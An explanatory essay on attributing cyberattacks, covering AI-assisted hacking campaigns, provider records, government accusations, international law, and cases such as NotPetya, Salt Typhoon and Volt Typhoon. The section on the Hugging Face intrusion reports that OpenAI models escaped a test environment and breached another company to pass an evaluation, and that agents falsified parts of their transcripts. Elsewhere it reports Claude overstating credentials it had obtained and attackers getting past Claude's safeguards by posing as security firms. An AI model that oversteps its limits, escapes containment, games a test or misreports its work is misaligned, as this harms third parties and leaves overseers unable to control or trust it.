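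### Skill and code as clues

Investigators have often inferred that a state was responsible because an operation seemed too difficult for anyone else. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". It describes how a lone French-speaking activist, criminals and a suspected Russian espionage operator all used Claude in campaigns against many victims. Anthropic traced another espionage operation to Chinese speakers, two of whom were undergraduates in Hunan province.

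Suppose 10 state groups and 200 criminal groups are all equally likely suspects at first. If only 8 of the state groups and 2 of the criminal groups have the skill for the intrusion, the chance that a state group did it is 80% (8 ÷ 10). If AI raises the number of capable criminal groups from 2 to 60, that chance falls to 12% (8 ÷ 68).

The number of techniques an attacker uses is also a poor guide to how well-resourced or dangerous they are. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques, which five years earlier might have suggested a well-resourced operation. The attacker they rated most dangerous used 30, but dozens of medium-risk attackers used about as many.

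AI can also make malware less useful for linking intrusions. The suspected Russian operator had agents that tested its malware against security products and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. This makes file fingerprints nearly useless, although analysts may still recognise the design if the agents change only what triggers an alarm. Models that write fluent English probably also remove language errors like APT1's "File no exist".

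But the people behind the attacks still make mistakes. According to Anthropic, one criminal who had automated the search for stolen passwords exposed the address of his own server.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, found an intruder in its production systems. Its monitoring software uses a language model to separate real warnings from routine noise, and a combination of these warnings revealed the intrusion, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company then had AI agents work through more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys in hours rather than the usual days.

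*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the security team first tried commercial models for this work, including Anthropic's. Safety filters blocked many of the requests because they contained real attack commands. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own computers.

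Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It knew that a system of autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, but it did not know which model the agents used or who operated them. It reported the case to the police.

The models belonged to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which did not know this either. They had left an isolated test environment during an evaluation of their hacking skills, and had broken into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July in an attempt to pass the test. OpenAI later published a technical report with this timeline:

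- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its own data.
- **19 July:** A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. The agents' actions inside OpenAI had triggered it, and nothing yet pointed to Hugging Face.
- **20 July:** OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials in an account with an outside service, where the agents had stored files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the breach. Its own investigation had also turned up the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.
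- **21 July:** OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

Different attackers can obtain the same stolen credential, so the matching credential alone showed only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. The storage account and the server name made the link much stronger. Investigators use the same kinds of evidence to identify human attackers, and nobody had to recognise the models by their behaviour.

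The quick attribution also depended on OpenAI's willingness to contact the victim, Hugging Face. A spy agency that found the credentials among its own files would have kept quiet, leaving Hugging Face with only the evidence it held itself.

OpenAI could have noticed sooner. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by agents in the same evaluation, but the staff on call said there was no need to stop it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* questioned whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis. OpenAI probably would have, since the alert on 19 July came from its own tools and led to the stored credentials, but confirming the link might have taken longer.

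Shortly after the announcement, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* urged readers to be sceptical, because the story came from OpenAI and also advertised its models' capabilities. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) has since described the attack in detail, after outside researchers went to OpenAI's offices and examined more than a thousand records of the agents' work. This largely settles whether the models carried out the attack. OpenAI's account of its response is less certain, because checking it was outside the researchers' remit.

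### Anthropic's accusation against a Chinese group

A model's provider may discover an attack before the victims do. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. It got Claude to help by claiming to work for legitimate security firms.

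The report gave no evidence for the link to China. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state operations, and that its targets fit the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The users mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not reveal.

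The overlap in infrastructure could be much stronger evidence than the working hours, but outsiders cannot judge it without knowing which servers were involved.

Critics complained mainly that the report contained no indicators of compromise. Murray (2025) explained in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that without them, other organisations could not check whether the same attackers had broken into their networks. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* contrasted the report with one published in October by the security company Volexity on another group believed to be linked to China. Volexity had included indicators and explained why it thought the group used a language model: the group's campaigns were fast and varied, and some of its decisions made no sense.

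Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research labs. That helps those partners, but the critics were right that it left everyone else unable to search for the intruders or compare the intruders' servers with those of known groups. Anthropic's 2026 report does include indicators for several operations.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, raised a different doubt. She told CyberScoop that it would make more sense for a Chinese state group to build its own model than to use one from an American company that was likely to notice. She suspected the group wanted to be seen. It may also simply have thought Claude was the best tool available. Anthropic has since linked the suspected Russian operator to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for APT29. If that is correct, state groups do use American models despite the risk, although this evidence also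 comes from Anthropic.

### What a provider's records can show

A victim's logs show only what happened in its own network. A model provider can have the account details, the IP address and time of each session, the user's instructions and the model's answers. Starting from one suspicious account, the provider's investigators can look for others with the same payment details or similar instructions. They can then list the intended targets, including some the attackers have not yet reached, and compare any servers mentioned in the instructions with those used by known groups.

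Anthropic also relied on account activity when it accused Alibaba of distillation, attributing 151 million exchanges from more than 3,500 accounts to the company (Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026).

A provider can also distinguish the hours when people work from the hours when their agents do. In one example from the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the human operator then took two to ten minutes to review its findings and approve the next step. The victim's logs would mostly show when Claude was active, which could be at any time of day, but Anthropic could see when a person gave an instruction.

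Intelligence agencies have to break into an attacker's computers to get a view like this, but the view can mislead because the account may belong to someone else. Many programs use a model through an API key, a secret code that identifies the paying customer. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. His requests were mixed with those of the keys' owners, so the records would at first have pointed to innocent customers.

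The records can be wrong too. Claude sometimes told GTG-1002's operators that it had obtained working credentials when it had not. In the Hugging Face case, METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Investigators therefore need to compare a provider's records with the victims' logs before concluding what an attacker did.

### Attackers who run their own model

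If attackers download a model and run it on their own computers, no provider has an account to examine or a copy of their instructions. Hugging Face valued the same privacy when it used GLM-5.2, because no stolen credentials or attack data left its systems.

| Evidence | Attacker uses a provider's model | Attacker runs its own model |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's logs | Available if the victim kept them | Available if the victim kept them |
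| Rented servers, domains and stolen credentials | Available to investigators who find them | Available to investigators who find them |
| Account and payment details for the model | With the provider, but possibly someone else's | None |
| Instructions to the model | With the provider | Only on the attacker's computers |
| Hours when people gave instructions | With the provider | Hard to separate from the agents' hours |

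A victim may not know which kind of model the attacker used. Hugging Face could not tell whether its intruder used a commercial model with the safeguards bypassed or a downloaded one. If it had suspected a commercial model, it could have asked the main providers to search their records for its internet addresses. If the model was downloaded, no provider would have had records to search.

The cases that AI providers publish come from attackers who used the providers' models. Saade expected states to build their own models, and attacks that use those will not appear in the providers' reports, however frequent they are.

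### Which model acted, and who directed it?

Identifying the model behind an attack usually does little to identify who was using it. In Anthropic's reports, Claude's users included suspected Chinese and Russian spies, a French-speaking activist and several kinds of criminals. A private model would be much stronger evidence. Only a small number of OpenAI employees had access to the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion. But outsiders who had never seen that model could hardly have recognised it, and the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was released to the public that month.

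The model can also do most of the work while people remain in charge. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in the GTG-1002 campaign, but people chose the targets, approved the move from scanning to breaking in, and decided which data to take. If Anthropic has identified those people correctly, their sponsor is as responsible as if they had done all the work themselves.

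No person chose Hugging Face as a target. OpenAI's employees had started the evaluation but had not asked for an intrusion. According to METR, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others passed tasks on.

Lin's three questions about the machine, the person and the responsible party have unusual answers here. Investigators know which systems the attack came from, but no person carried it out. OpenAI is the obvious responsible party because it ran the models and had reduced their safeguards for the test, but Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record expected the case to raise questions about legal liability.

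A government accused of an intrusion could likewise claim that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions. Investigators would need the instructions to test that claim, and a government that ran its own model would have the only copy.

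## Who accuses attackers in public, and how?

Security companies, government agencies, prosecutors, finance ministries and heads of government make public attributions, which are accusations that name the party responsible. These accusers use different standards of proof and reveal different parts of the evidence.

| Form | Standard of proof | What it usually discloses | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
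| Company report | The company's own, often a confidence level | Malware, indicators and habits, but seldom victims' names | Customers search their networks, and other firms test the claim |
| Technical advisory | The agencies' own | Indicators, TTPs and fixes, with little on who is responsible | Defenders hunt for intruders and patch flaws |
| Government statement, alone or joint | The government's own, sometimes given as a probability | The responsible party, but little evidence | Protests, expulsions, sanctions |
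| Sanctions | In the US, reason to believe; in the EU, a solid factual basis that courts can review | Names and a short statement of reasons | Frozen assets and a ban on business |
| Indictment | Probable cause; a conviction needs proof beyond reasonable doubt | Names, dates, accounts and servers | Arrest warrants, and a trial if police catch the suspect |

An indictment usually gives the public the most detail. US prosecutors must show a grand jury probable cause, roughly a reasonable basis for believing the suspects committed the crime, but the grand jury hears no defence. A minister's statement need not meet any outside standard. EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker*, from a European research project that catalogues cyber incidents, notes that official political accusations usually come with less evidence than legal ones.

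Governments often combine these forms or build on a company's report. US prosecutors charged five officers of Unit 61398 in 2014, 15 months after Mandiant's report on APT1. In March 2024 the Justice Department's *Seven Hackers Associated with Chinese Government Charged with Computer Intrusions* announced charges against members of APT31, a group working for China's Ministry of State Security, and the Treasury sanctioned two of them at the same time. Trials are rare because most suspects stay out of reach. The 12 Chinese nationals charged in March 2025, including the i-Soon employees, were all still at large, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers who targeted key US infrastructure charged by Justice Department*.

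### How often, by whom and how late?

*Contested Public Attributions of Cyber Incidents and the Role of Academia* (Egloff, 2019) observed that public attribution went from very rare to regular in about five years. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* now covers 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024. Somebody eventually names a culprit in the vast majority of the incidents it records, but the dataset relies on public sources, so it misses any intrusion that the victim kept quiet.

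Most public accusations come from democracies, and companies make more of them than governments do. Americans accuse most often, and the accused are mostly in China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Within the EU, accusers in Slovakia make the most accusations because a large security company is based there. These counts therefore depend partly on where security companies are based and are a poor measure of which countries attack most.

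Most accusations come within four months of the start of an incident, though some take more than four years. The quick ones include cases in which criminals name themselves to pressure a victim. Official and legal accusations take longer. The United States blamed North Korea for WannaCry after seven months, and Germany blamed APT28 in 2025 for an August 2024 intrusion into its air traffic control.

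EuRepoC finds that the average delay is falling. Part of the fall may be an artefact if EuRepoC groups incidents by the year they began, because an incident from last year cannot yet have a delay of four years.

Governments rarely accuse attackers jointly. In *2025 Cyber Activity Balance*, Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp (2026) counted 179 operations against EU targets in 2025 but no joint attribution of a specific incident in an EU country. They found five joint attributions of incidents elsewhere, and EU members had joined two of them. They count an attribution as joint only if several countries make one shared assessment, so separate statements on the same day do not qualify.

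### How a government decides

A government that knows who attacked it can tell the public, complain to the attacker in private or keep quiet. *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2021) sets out the considerations for this choice, starting with the government's aim. A government may want to establish which behaviour is unacceptable, to deter the attacker, or to force it to rebuild its tools. It may also want to help defenders, show unity with allies, or win credit and funding for its own agencies.

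The aim of an accusation affects which cases are worth publicising. Espionage cases are poorly suited to setting norms, because most states spy and international law has few rules on spying in peacetime. If the aim is to make the attacker spend time and money, exposing expensive, unknown tools works better than exposing ones that anybody can download. Some attackers welcome the attention. If Islamic State briefly knocked a British government website offline, for example, an official accusation might only make the group look more dangerous than it is.

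The risk to intelligence sources is a reason not to accuse attackers publicly. An accusation can reveal what a government is able to see, and the attackers may then abandon servers that the government or an ally was watching. But if the agency keeps some access, it can benefit from watching the attackers clean up. A government cannot always choose whether a group is exposed, because a company or newspaper tracking the same group may publish first.

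Diplomacy affects whether and when a government makes a public accusation. Accusing a state can spoil negotiations or add pressure to them. The 2014 charges against the Chinese officers came out while the United States and China were preparing a summit, and made cybersecurity a priority for their presidents. Accusing with allies carries more weight but takes longer to arrange. Publicly declaring who is responsible can also prejudice a later trial.

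How certain a government needs to be depends on these drawbacks. Suppose a correct accusation gains it 10 points and a wrong one loses it 40. It should accuse only if it is more than 80% sure (10 × 0.8 = 40 × 0.2). If the accusation also exposes a source worth 4 points, the threshold rises to 88%. Edwards and Axelrod (2017) analysed the choice with game theory and found that it also depends on how vulnerable the attacker is and what each side believes about the other, and that the victim sometimes does best to tolerate the attack.

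Egloff and Smeets apply their framework to a case where the sources were easy to protect. On 10 April 2018, four GRU officers flew to Amsterdam on diplomatic passports. Three days later, after a British tip, Dutch officers caught them outside the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, in a car with equipment for breaking into its network. The organisation was testing samples from the poisoning in Britain of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy.

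The Dutch expelled the men but said nothing in public until October, when they showed the passports, photographs of the equipment and a receipt for a taxi from the GRU barracks to the Moscow airport. They lost little by publishing this evidence, because it came from the men's luggage. Publishing evidence from inside Cozy Bear's network would have ended their access to it. The Dutch and British had used the six months since the expulsion to recruit allies. The United States charged seven GRU officers on the day of the Dutch announcement, and within another day 17 more states, the EU and NATO had offered support or made accusations of their own.

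### NotPetya: one accusation in several versions

A similar coalition had accused Russia over NotPetya eight months earlier. On 27 June 2017 the malware spread through an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. It disabled computers at Ukrainian banks and ministries, then at multinationals including the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days. In January 2018 The Washington Post reported that the CIA had concluded with high confidence that the GRU was responsible, but the US government had not yet said so officially.

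On 15 February 2018, a British Foreign Office minister blamed the Russian government, specifically its military, for the NotPetya cyberattack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called Russian military responsibility almost certain. Denmark then blamed Russia too. Hours later, the White House accused the Russian military of launching "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history" and promised international consequences. Australia, Canada and New Zealand also blamed Russia within about a day. Russia called the accusations groundless.

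The governments' claims differed. Australia blamed "Russian state sponsored actors", while Canada's signals intelligence agency referred only to "actors in Russia". New Zealand noted its partners' attribution and supported them in condemning the attack. These differences may reflect caution, law or diplomacy as much as evidence.

There were also fewer independent investigations than accusers. Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, and Australia said it had consulted Britain and the United States. If all five relied on one intercepted message, their agreement would add little to the evidence, although each had some opportunity to object. The coalition mainly showed that these governments were willing to confront Russia together.

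The statements gave the public very little evidence, but more came out as the response escalated. The US Treasury cited NotPetya when it sanctioned the GRU in March 2018, and the EU sanctioned the GRU unit responsible in July 2020. The roles of individual officers became public only with the US indictment that October, more than three years after the attack.

### Salt Typhoon: naming the suppliers

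The discovery of the Chinese group Salt Typhoon in US telecoms networks began on federal networks. Threat hunters from CISA first noticed the group there, without yet knowing how far its campaign reached, the agency's director, Jen Easterly, said in CyberScoop's *CISA director says threat hunters spotted Salt Typhoon on federal networks*. According to Cybersecurity Dive, that finding allowed law enforcement to use legal process to examine virtual private servers, rented machines that the intruders worked from. Information from those servers helped investigators connect the activity to the telecoms intrusions.

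Officials began to investigate the intrusions into telecoms companies in late spring 2024. The public learned of them from The Wall Street Journal, according to Route Fifty's *US agencies assessed Chinese telecom hackers likely hit data center* (2025). Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024) reported that officials admitted in December that they did not know the full extent of the campaign and that the intruders were still inside the networks. By then officials had counted at least nine breached telecoms companies, and the campaign had run for up to two years.

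The US Treasury made the first formal accusation against a supplier in January 2025, when it sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology for direct involvement. On 27 August, 23 agencies from 13 countries published a joint advisory, the NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025). The agencies included Japanese police and the intelligence services of Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain. The advisory named Sichuan Juxinhe and two more companies, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie, as suppliers of cyber products and services to Chinese intelligence, including units of the army and the Ministry of State Security.

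Most of the advisory is for network defenders. It lists the flaws the intruders exploited, all already public, and the changes they made to routers. For instance, the intruders often labelled their own list of permitted addresses "20" and opened remote access on ports numbered in the pattern 22x22. The agencies also published internet addresses and detection rules. They acknowledged that they often still did not know how the intruders first got in, and asked victims for more information.

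The agencies declined to use any security company's name for the group because the activity they tracked only partly overlapped with Salt Typhoon and four similar labels. According to CISA (2025), the advisory was based on investigations in several countries up to July that year. Those investigations support the technical findings, but the passage naming the three companies gives no evidence linking them to the intrusions. It also leaves open whether the companies' employees broke into networks or only supplied those who did.

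The FBI notified at least 600 organisations, including some that the intruders had only shown interest in, according to Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon's Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers*. The Salt Typhoon campaign affected about 200 organisations in the United States.

### Accusations in 2026

Governments continued to name private companies in 2026. On 26 August the US Justice Department accused QTFY, a group working through the Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology Company, of attacking American networks since 2018. As part of the accusation, the authorities seized three internet domains, published an FBI agent's sworn affidavit, and released an advisory with indicators of compromise (Kapko, 2026, *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*).

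The affidavit made unusually specific claims in public. It described a scanning platform, QScan, that handled more than two million tasks on one day in 2024. It also described attacks that September in which the group used previously unknown flaws in Ivanti products to break into three national laboratories, the National Institutes of Health and other organisations. The seized domains were all used in those attacks. The Washington Times (2026) reported that court documents also listed the Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army among QTFY's customers. To justify the seizures, the government claimed probable cause to believe that the hackers had used the domains illegally.

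The press release went further than the affidavit by calling the Senate, the Federal Reserve, NASA and other bodies victims. Vicens and Satter (2026), in *US officials revise claims that government agencies were hacked by Chinese*, reported that the Justice Department changed this to "among the targets" two days later. The department said the edits made the release match the affidavit. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later*, points out that the affidavit still described confirmed breaches, but fewer of them. The affidavit is the better source for what investigators are prepared to swear to.

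Other accusations that year took different forms:

- **7 April:** CISA and five other US agencies issued an advisory on Iranian-affiliated attackers who were exploiting industrial controllers in US infrastructure.
- **August:** The US Treasury sanctioned hackers linked to Iran's intelligence ministry over breaches of US infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *U.S. Sanctions Iran-Linked Hackers Behind Critical Infrastructure Breaches* (2026).
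- **8 October:** Ten agencies from seven countries published the FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), which accused the Chinese company Integrity Technology Group of enabling the theft of sensitive data worldwide. The US Treasury had already sanctioned the company in January 2025.

### When is a state legally responsible?

Calling hackers "state-sponsored" is a political or intelligence judgement, and it may not meet international law's requirements for holding a state responsible. A state is responsible for what its own organs do, including its army and intelligence services. If GRU officers released NotPetya, Russia is responsible for it, whether or not anyone finds an order from the Kremlin.

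State responsibility is harder to establish when the hackers are outside the government. Finlay and Payne explain in *The Attribution Problem and Cyber Armed Attacks* that a state is responsible for these hackers' actions if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if it later adopts their conduct as its own. International courts have disagreed about how much control is enough.

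- **Effective control:** the state must control the specific operation. The International Court of Justice set this standard in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States over its support for the Contra rebels.
- **Overall control:** a looser test, from the Yugoslavia tribunal's *Tadić* judgment of 1999. It applied to an organised, hierarchical group, which many hacker networks are not. The International Court of Justice rejected it in 2007.

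Providing money, equipment or a safe haven is not enough to meet either test. The tests could be applied to the allegations in a December 2025 advisory, which Rottinger and colleagues summarise. It accused a body established on behalf of the Kremlin of creating NoName057(16), a supposedly volunteer group that floods websites with traffic. The body's employees allegedly helped develop the group's software, paid for servers and chose targets. Choosing the target of a particular attack would be good evidence of effective control, but paying for servers would not.

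The same advisory linked another group, CARR, to the GRU and reported that some of its members had left to found Z-Pentest because they were unhappy with the GRU's funding. Z-Pentest later opened a valve at a Norwegian dam for several hours. Russia's earlier support for its founders would not make Russia legally responsible for that. An intrusion by a contractor like i-Soon could count as the state's act if an official ordered it, but probably not if the company carried it out hoping to find a buyer.

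Delay can also make it harder for a state to justify responding with force. Self-defence is lawful only against an armed attack, a threshold that few if any known cyberattacks have reached. It also traditionally requires an immediate need to act. When the White House blamed North Korea for WannaCry, an official defended the delay by saying it was important to "do it right". Finlay and Payne argue that by then a claim of self-defence would probably have failed, even if the attack had been serious enough to count as an armed attack.

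They propose requiring strict proof from a state that wants to use force, and much less proof for peaceful remedies. Under the lower standard, a state could be liable for an attack from its territory even without evidence that it was involved. This would encourage governments to help investigators, but because attackers use other people's machines, a country could be liable for an attack that was only routed through it. In Lin's scenario, the traffic came from Karen's hijacked computer in Arkansas, so the United States would be liable.

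### Must the accuser publish its evidence?

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed that when states are accused of wrongful acts, the accusations "should be substantiated". They added that an attack's apparent origin in a country's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to blame its government. The General Assembly called on states to be guided by the report, but the norm is voluntary and does not specify how much evidence is enough or who should see it.

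American and British government lawyers have said that international law does not oblige a state to publish the evidence behind an attribution. Governments have a strong practical reason to keep evidence secret when it comes from an intercepted call or a compromised camera. But a government that is wrong or lying can also ask to be believed without evidence. Rupp (2024) notes in *Striking the Right Balance* that Russia and China also publicly accuse other states. Anyone who accepts a Western accusation without evidence needs a reason to treat Russian and Chinese accusations differently.

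Rupp argues that governments should explain and justify their accusations while holding some information back. This is often feasible because defenders and sceptics need different information. A list of server addresses helps defenders but does not show who rented the servers. The Salt Typhoon advisory contained a great deal for defenders but little for sceptics. A government could justify its accusation more fully without exposing a source by stating its confidence level, the alternatives it considered, and which parts of the claim rest on secret intelligence.

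Public attributions are often not transparent or verifiable, and Egloff has called for international mechanisms to strengthen trust in them, according to the University of Oxford's *Florian Egloff Publishes on the Public Attribution of Cyber Incidents*. An independent body could check technical evidence from victims and companies fairly easily. But to check an accusation that depends on an intercepted order, it would have to see the intercept, and intelligence agencies that hesitate to share such material with allies are unlikely to share it with an international panel.

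## What are the limits of public attribution?

Outsiders often cannot check a public accusation because the best evidence is secret. Public accusations are also a selective record of what attackers have done. Accused states deny them and make accusations of their own, and attackers often continue after being named.

### Who people believe

Most people have to judge an accusation by who makes it. Leal and Musgrave (2022) tested this in two survey experiments on Americans, reported in *Cheerleading in Cyberspace*. Supporters of both parties responded much more favourably to a judgement from independent experts than to one from the intelligence community. This is a problem for governments, because the agencies usually have the better evidence. When a question tied the attribution to punishing the attacker, Democrats seemed to answer strategically to avoid endorsing a proposal by President Trump.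 Such surveys may therefore partly measure what people think of a government rather than of its evidence.

The accuser's stated certainty also affects public support. In an experiment described in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), Ryan Shandler and other researchers found that the public needs about 60% certainty before it supports retaliation, though the threshold varies with the suspected country. According to the study itself, *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), people rely on their existing political views of that country when the evidence is unclear.

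A threshold of 60% is low, because a government that retaliated whenever it was exactly 60% sure would hit the wrong country 40% of the time. Public opinion is therefore a weak check on a government that overstates its case, especially against an unpopular rival.

Some secret evidence comes out later, as it did when US prosecutors published their complaint over the Sony attack. Security companies can also check the technical part of a claim against their own customers' records. These safeguards probably confirm correct accusations more often than they expose wrong ones, because a government has much more reason to publish evidence that proves it right than an intercept that it misread.

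### Solar Sunrise: the suspects were teenagers

In February 1998 intruders broke into unclassified US military computers through a known flaw in the Solaris operating system. The United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, and some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. Officials suspected that Iraq was trying to disrupt these preparations. Within weeks, investigators traced the attacks, which they called Solar Sunrise, to two teenagers in California and an Israeli teenager, Ehud Tenenbaum, who had coached them.

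The US government had not formally accused Iraq, so this was a mistaken suspicion rather than a mistaken public attribution. But officials had to take the suspicion seriously while deciding whether to go to war. Both clues were weak, because the Emirati provider was only a relay and teenagers were trying to break into military computers whether or not there was a crisis.

Investigators identified the right people because the suspects lived in the United States and an allied country, where the police could search their homes and question them. If the trail had ended at a server in a hostile country, Iraq might have remained the main suspect for years. Like the list of exposed false flags, the list of known misattributions therefore probably omits the hardest cases.

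### Whose attacks become public

On 1 October 2018 Citizen Lab, a small research group at the University of Toronto, reported that an operator it linked to the Saudi government had infected the phone of the Saudi dissident Omar Abdulaziz with Pegasus, a commercial spyware program. Abdulaziz had been working with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, whom Saudi agents murdered the day after the report. Security companies rarely report on spyware cases like this one.

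In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay measured how rarely security companies report publicly on attacks against civil society, such as activists, journalists and charities. They collected 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018, 629 from security companies and 71 from independent research centres. Only 82 of the companies' reports (13%) mentioned such attacks, and only 22 made them the main subject. Eight tracked the targeted use of commercial spyware.

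Public reports tend to neglect attacks on activists, mainly for commercial reasons. Security companies publish free reports largely to advertise their paid services, so they favour new techniques, prominent victims and notorious attackers. Activists have little money to spend on security, and attackers can often break into their accounts with simple methods that make a dull report.

The two kinds of investigator also blamed different states for the attacks on civil society.

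| Suspected state | Attributed by companies | Attributed by independent centres |
|---|---|---|
| China, Russia or Iran | 35 (88%) | 6 (35%) |
| Any other | 5 (12%) | 11 (65%) |

The other states in the independent reports included Mexico, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia, none of which appeared in the companies' attributions.

These figures do not show which list is closer to the truth, because nobody knows what share of all attacks target civil society, and Citizen Lab looks for such attacks. A better test is how companies described a group they already tracked. In one APT28 email campaign, civil society made up 21% of the targets, just behind governments at 24%. In another, the company Secureworks found that civil society made up 36%. Yet of 57 commercial reports on APT28, only 15 mentioned civil society and two gave it priority. Companies evidently left out victims they could have reported.

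A company's nationality also affects which attackers it reports on. Most threat intelligence companies are in North America, where customers worry most about China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group has the opposite focus, and its report *美相关 APT 组织分析报告* is entirely about groups it links to the United States. Only about half of the commercial reports named a government, partly because doing so can bring repercussions for the company. Governments have diplomatic reasons to keep quiet about their allies' operations and will not publicise their own.

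Lenny Zeltser, a security specialist, told Cybersecurity Dive that companies sometimes have to concentrate on what they know best, and that taxpayer-funded organisations should fill any gaps. This is a fair defence of the companies, and no single report is wrong just because the record is selective. But a country's absence from such a record is weak evidence that it does not hack.

### China's answer on Volt Typhoon

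In April 2024 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC) responded to the accusations about Volt Typhoon with the first of three reports, *Volt Typhoon* (2024). The report makes one fair criticism, that Microsoft and the Five Eyes governments had described the group's methods and malware but had not explained why they blamed China. The malware does little to explain why. For example, one of the samples that CISA analysed is a ready-made network scanner that any attacker could use.

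CVERC's own explanation is much weaker. It searched for 29 published malware samples on VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, and found 13. VirusTotal associated these with five internet addresses, all of which appeared in a report by the security company ThreatMon on the ransomware group Dark Power. CVERC concluded that Volt Typhoon was more likely a criminal gang. It argued that US agencies had invented the link to China to get more money from Congress, since their heads had testified about the group days before the president's budget was due.

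The shared addresses are almost worthless as evidence because they belong to Microsoft and to content-delivery networks, which ordinary Windows computers contact in the background. VirusTotal's test machines would probably have recorded them whatever program they were running. The budget argument gives a motive for exaggeration but does not show who broke into the networks.

ThreatMon later removed the addresses from its report. CVERC's second report, citing an anonymous source, claimed that US intelligence had pressed the company to remove them. ThreatMon's technology chief denied this in The Record's *Chinese cyber agency accused of 'false and baseless' claims* and said that further analysis had suggested the addresses might be wrong. Trellix, another company whose research CVERC had used, also rejected the link to Dark Power. According to The Record's *Beijing accused of misusing Western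 research*, CVERC also misread Mandiant's statement that it had not directly observed Volt Typhoon break into a certain Ivanti product. CVERC treated this as contradicting CISA's warning about such attacks, but Mandiant was only describing what it had seen itself.

The third report claimed that the US government was behind Volt Typhoon. SentinelOne's *China’s Influence Ops* found no new evidence in it, only old leaked US documents. The Chinese government's account was also inconsistent. In October 2024, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spokesperson’s Remarks on Report Revealing Truths of US Hyping up* still endorsed the earlier finding that Volt Typhoon was an international ransomware group.

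Two months later, Chinese officials may have come close to admitting responsibility. Schneier, in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that, at a secret meeting with American officials, they had linked the intrusions to US support for Taiwan. The account comes from unnamed sources, and SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* describes the remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". The account supports the accusation but does not prove it.

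### China's accusation over its time centre

On 19 October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of attacking the National Time Service Center, which sets the country's standard time. Fortune's *China accuses U.S. National Security Agency of using ‘special cyberattack weapons’* (2025) noted that the ministry claimed to have evidence but gave none in its post. CNCERT, the national internet emergency centre, gave more detail in a technical report, which Huanqiu published as *铁证如山!美方网攻我国授时中心过程公布* (the title begins "Ironclad evidence").

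According to CNCERT, the NSA began spying on the phones of more than ten employees in March 2022. One phone belonged to a network administrator and held the login details for an office computer. The intruders used that computer more than 80 times between April and August 2023 to explore the centre's network. They then installed malware, upgraded it in spring 2024 and moved on to an authentication server and a firewall. CNCERT counted 42 tools, modules and malicious files.

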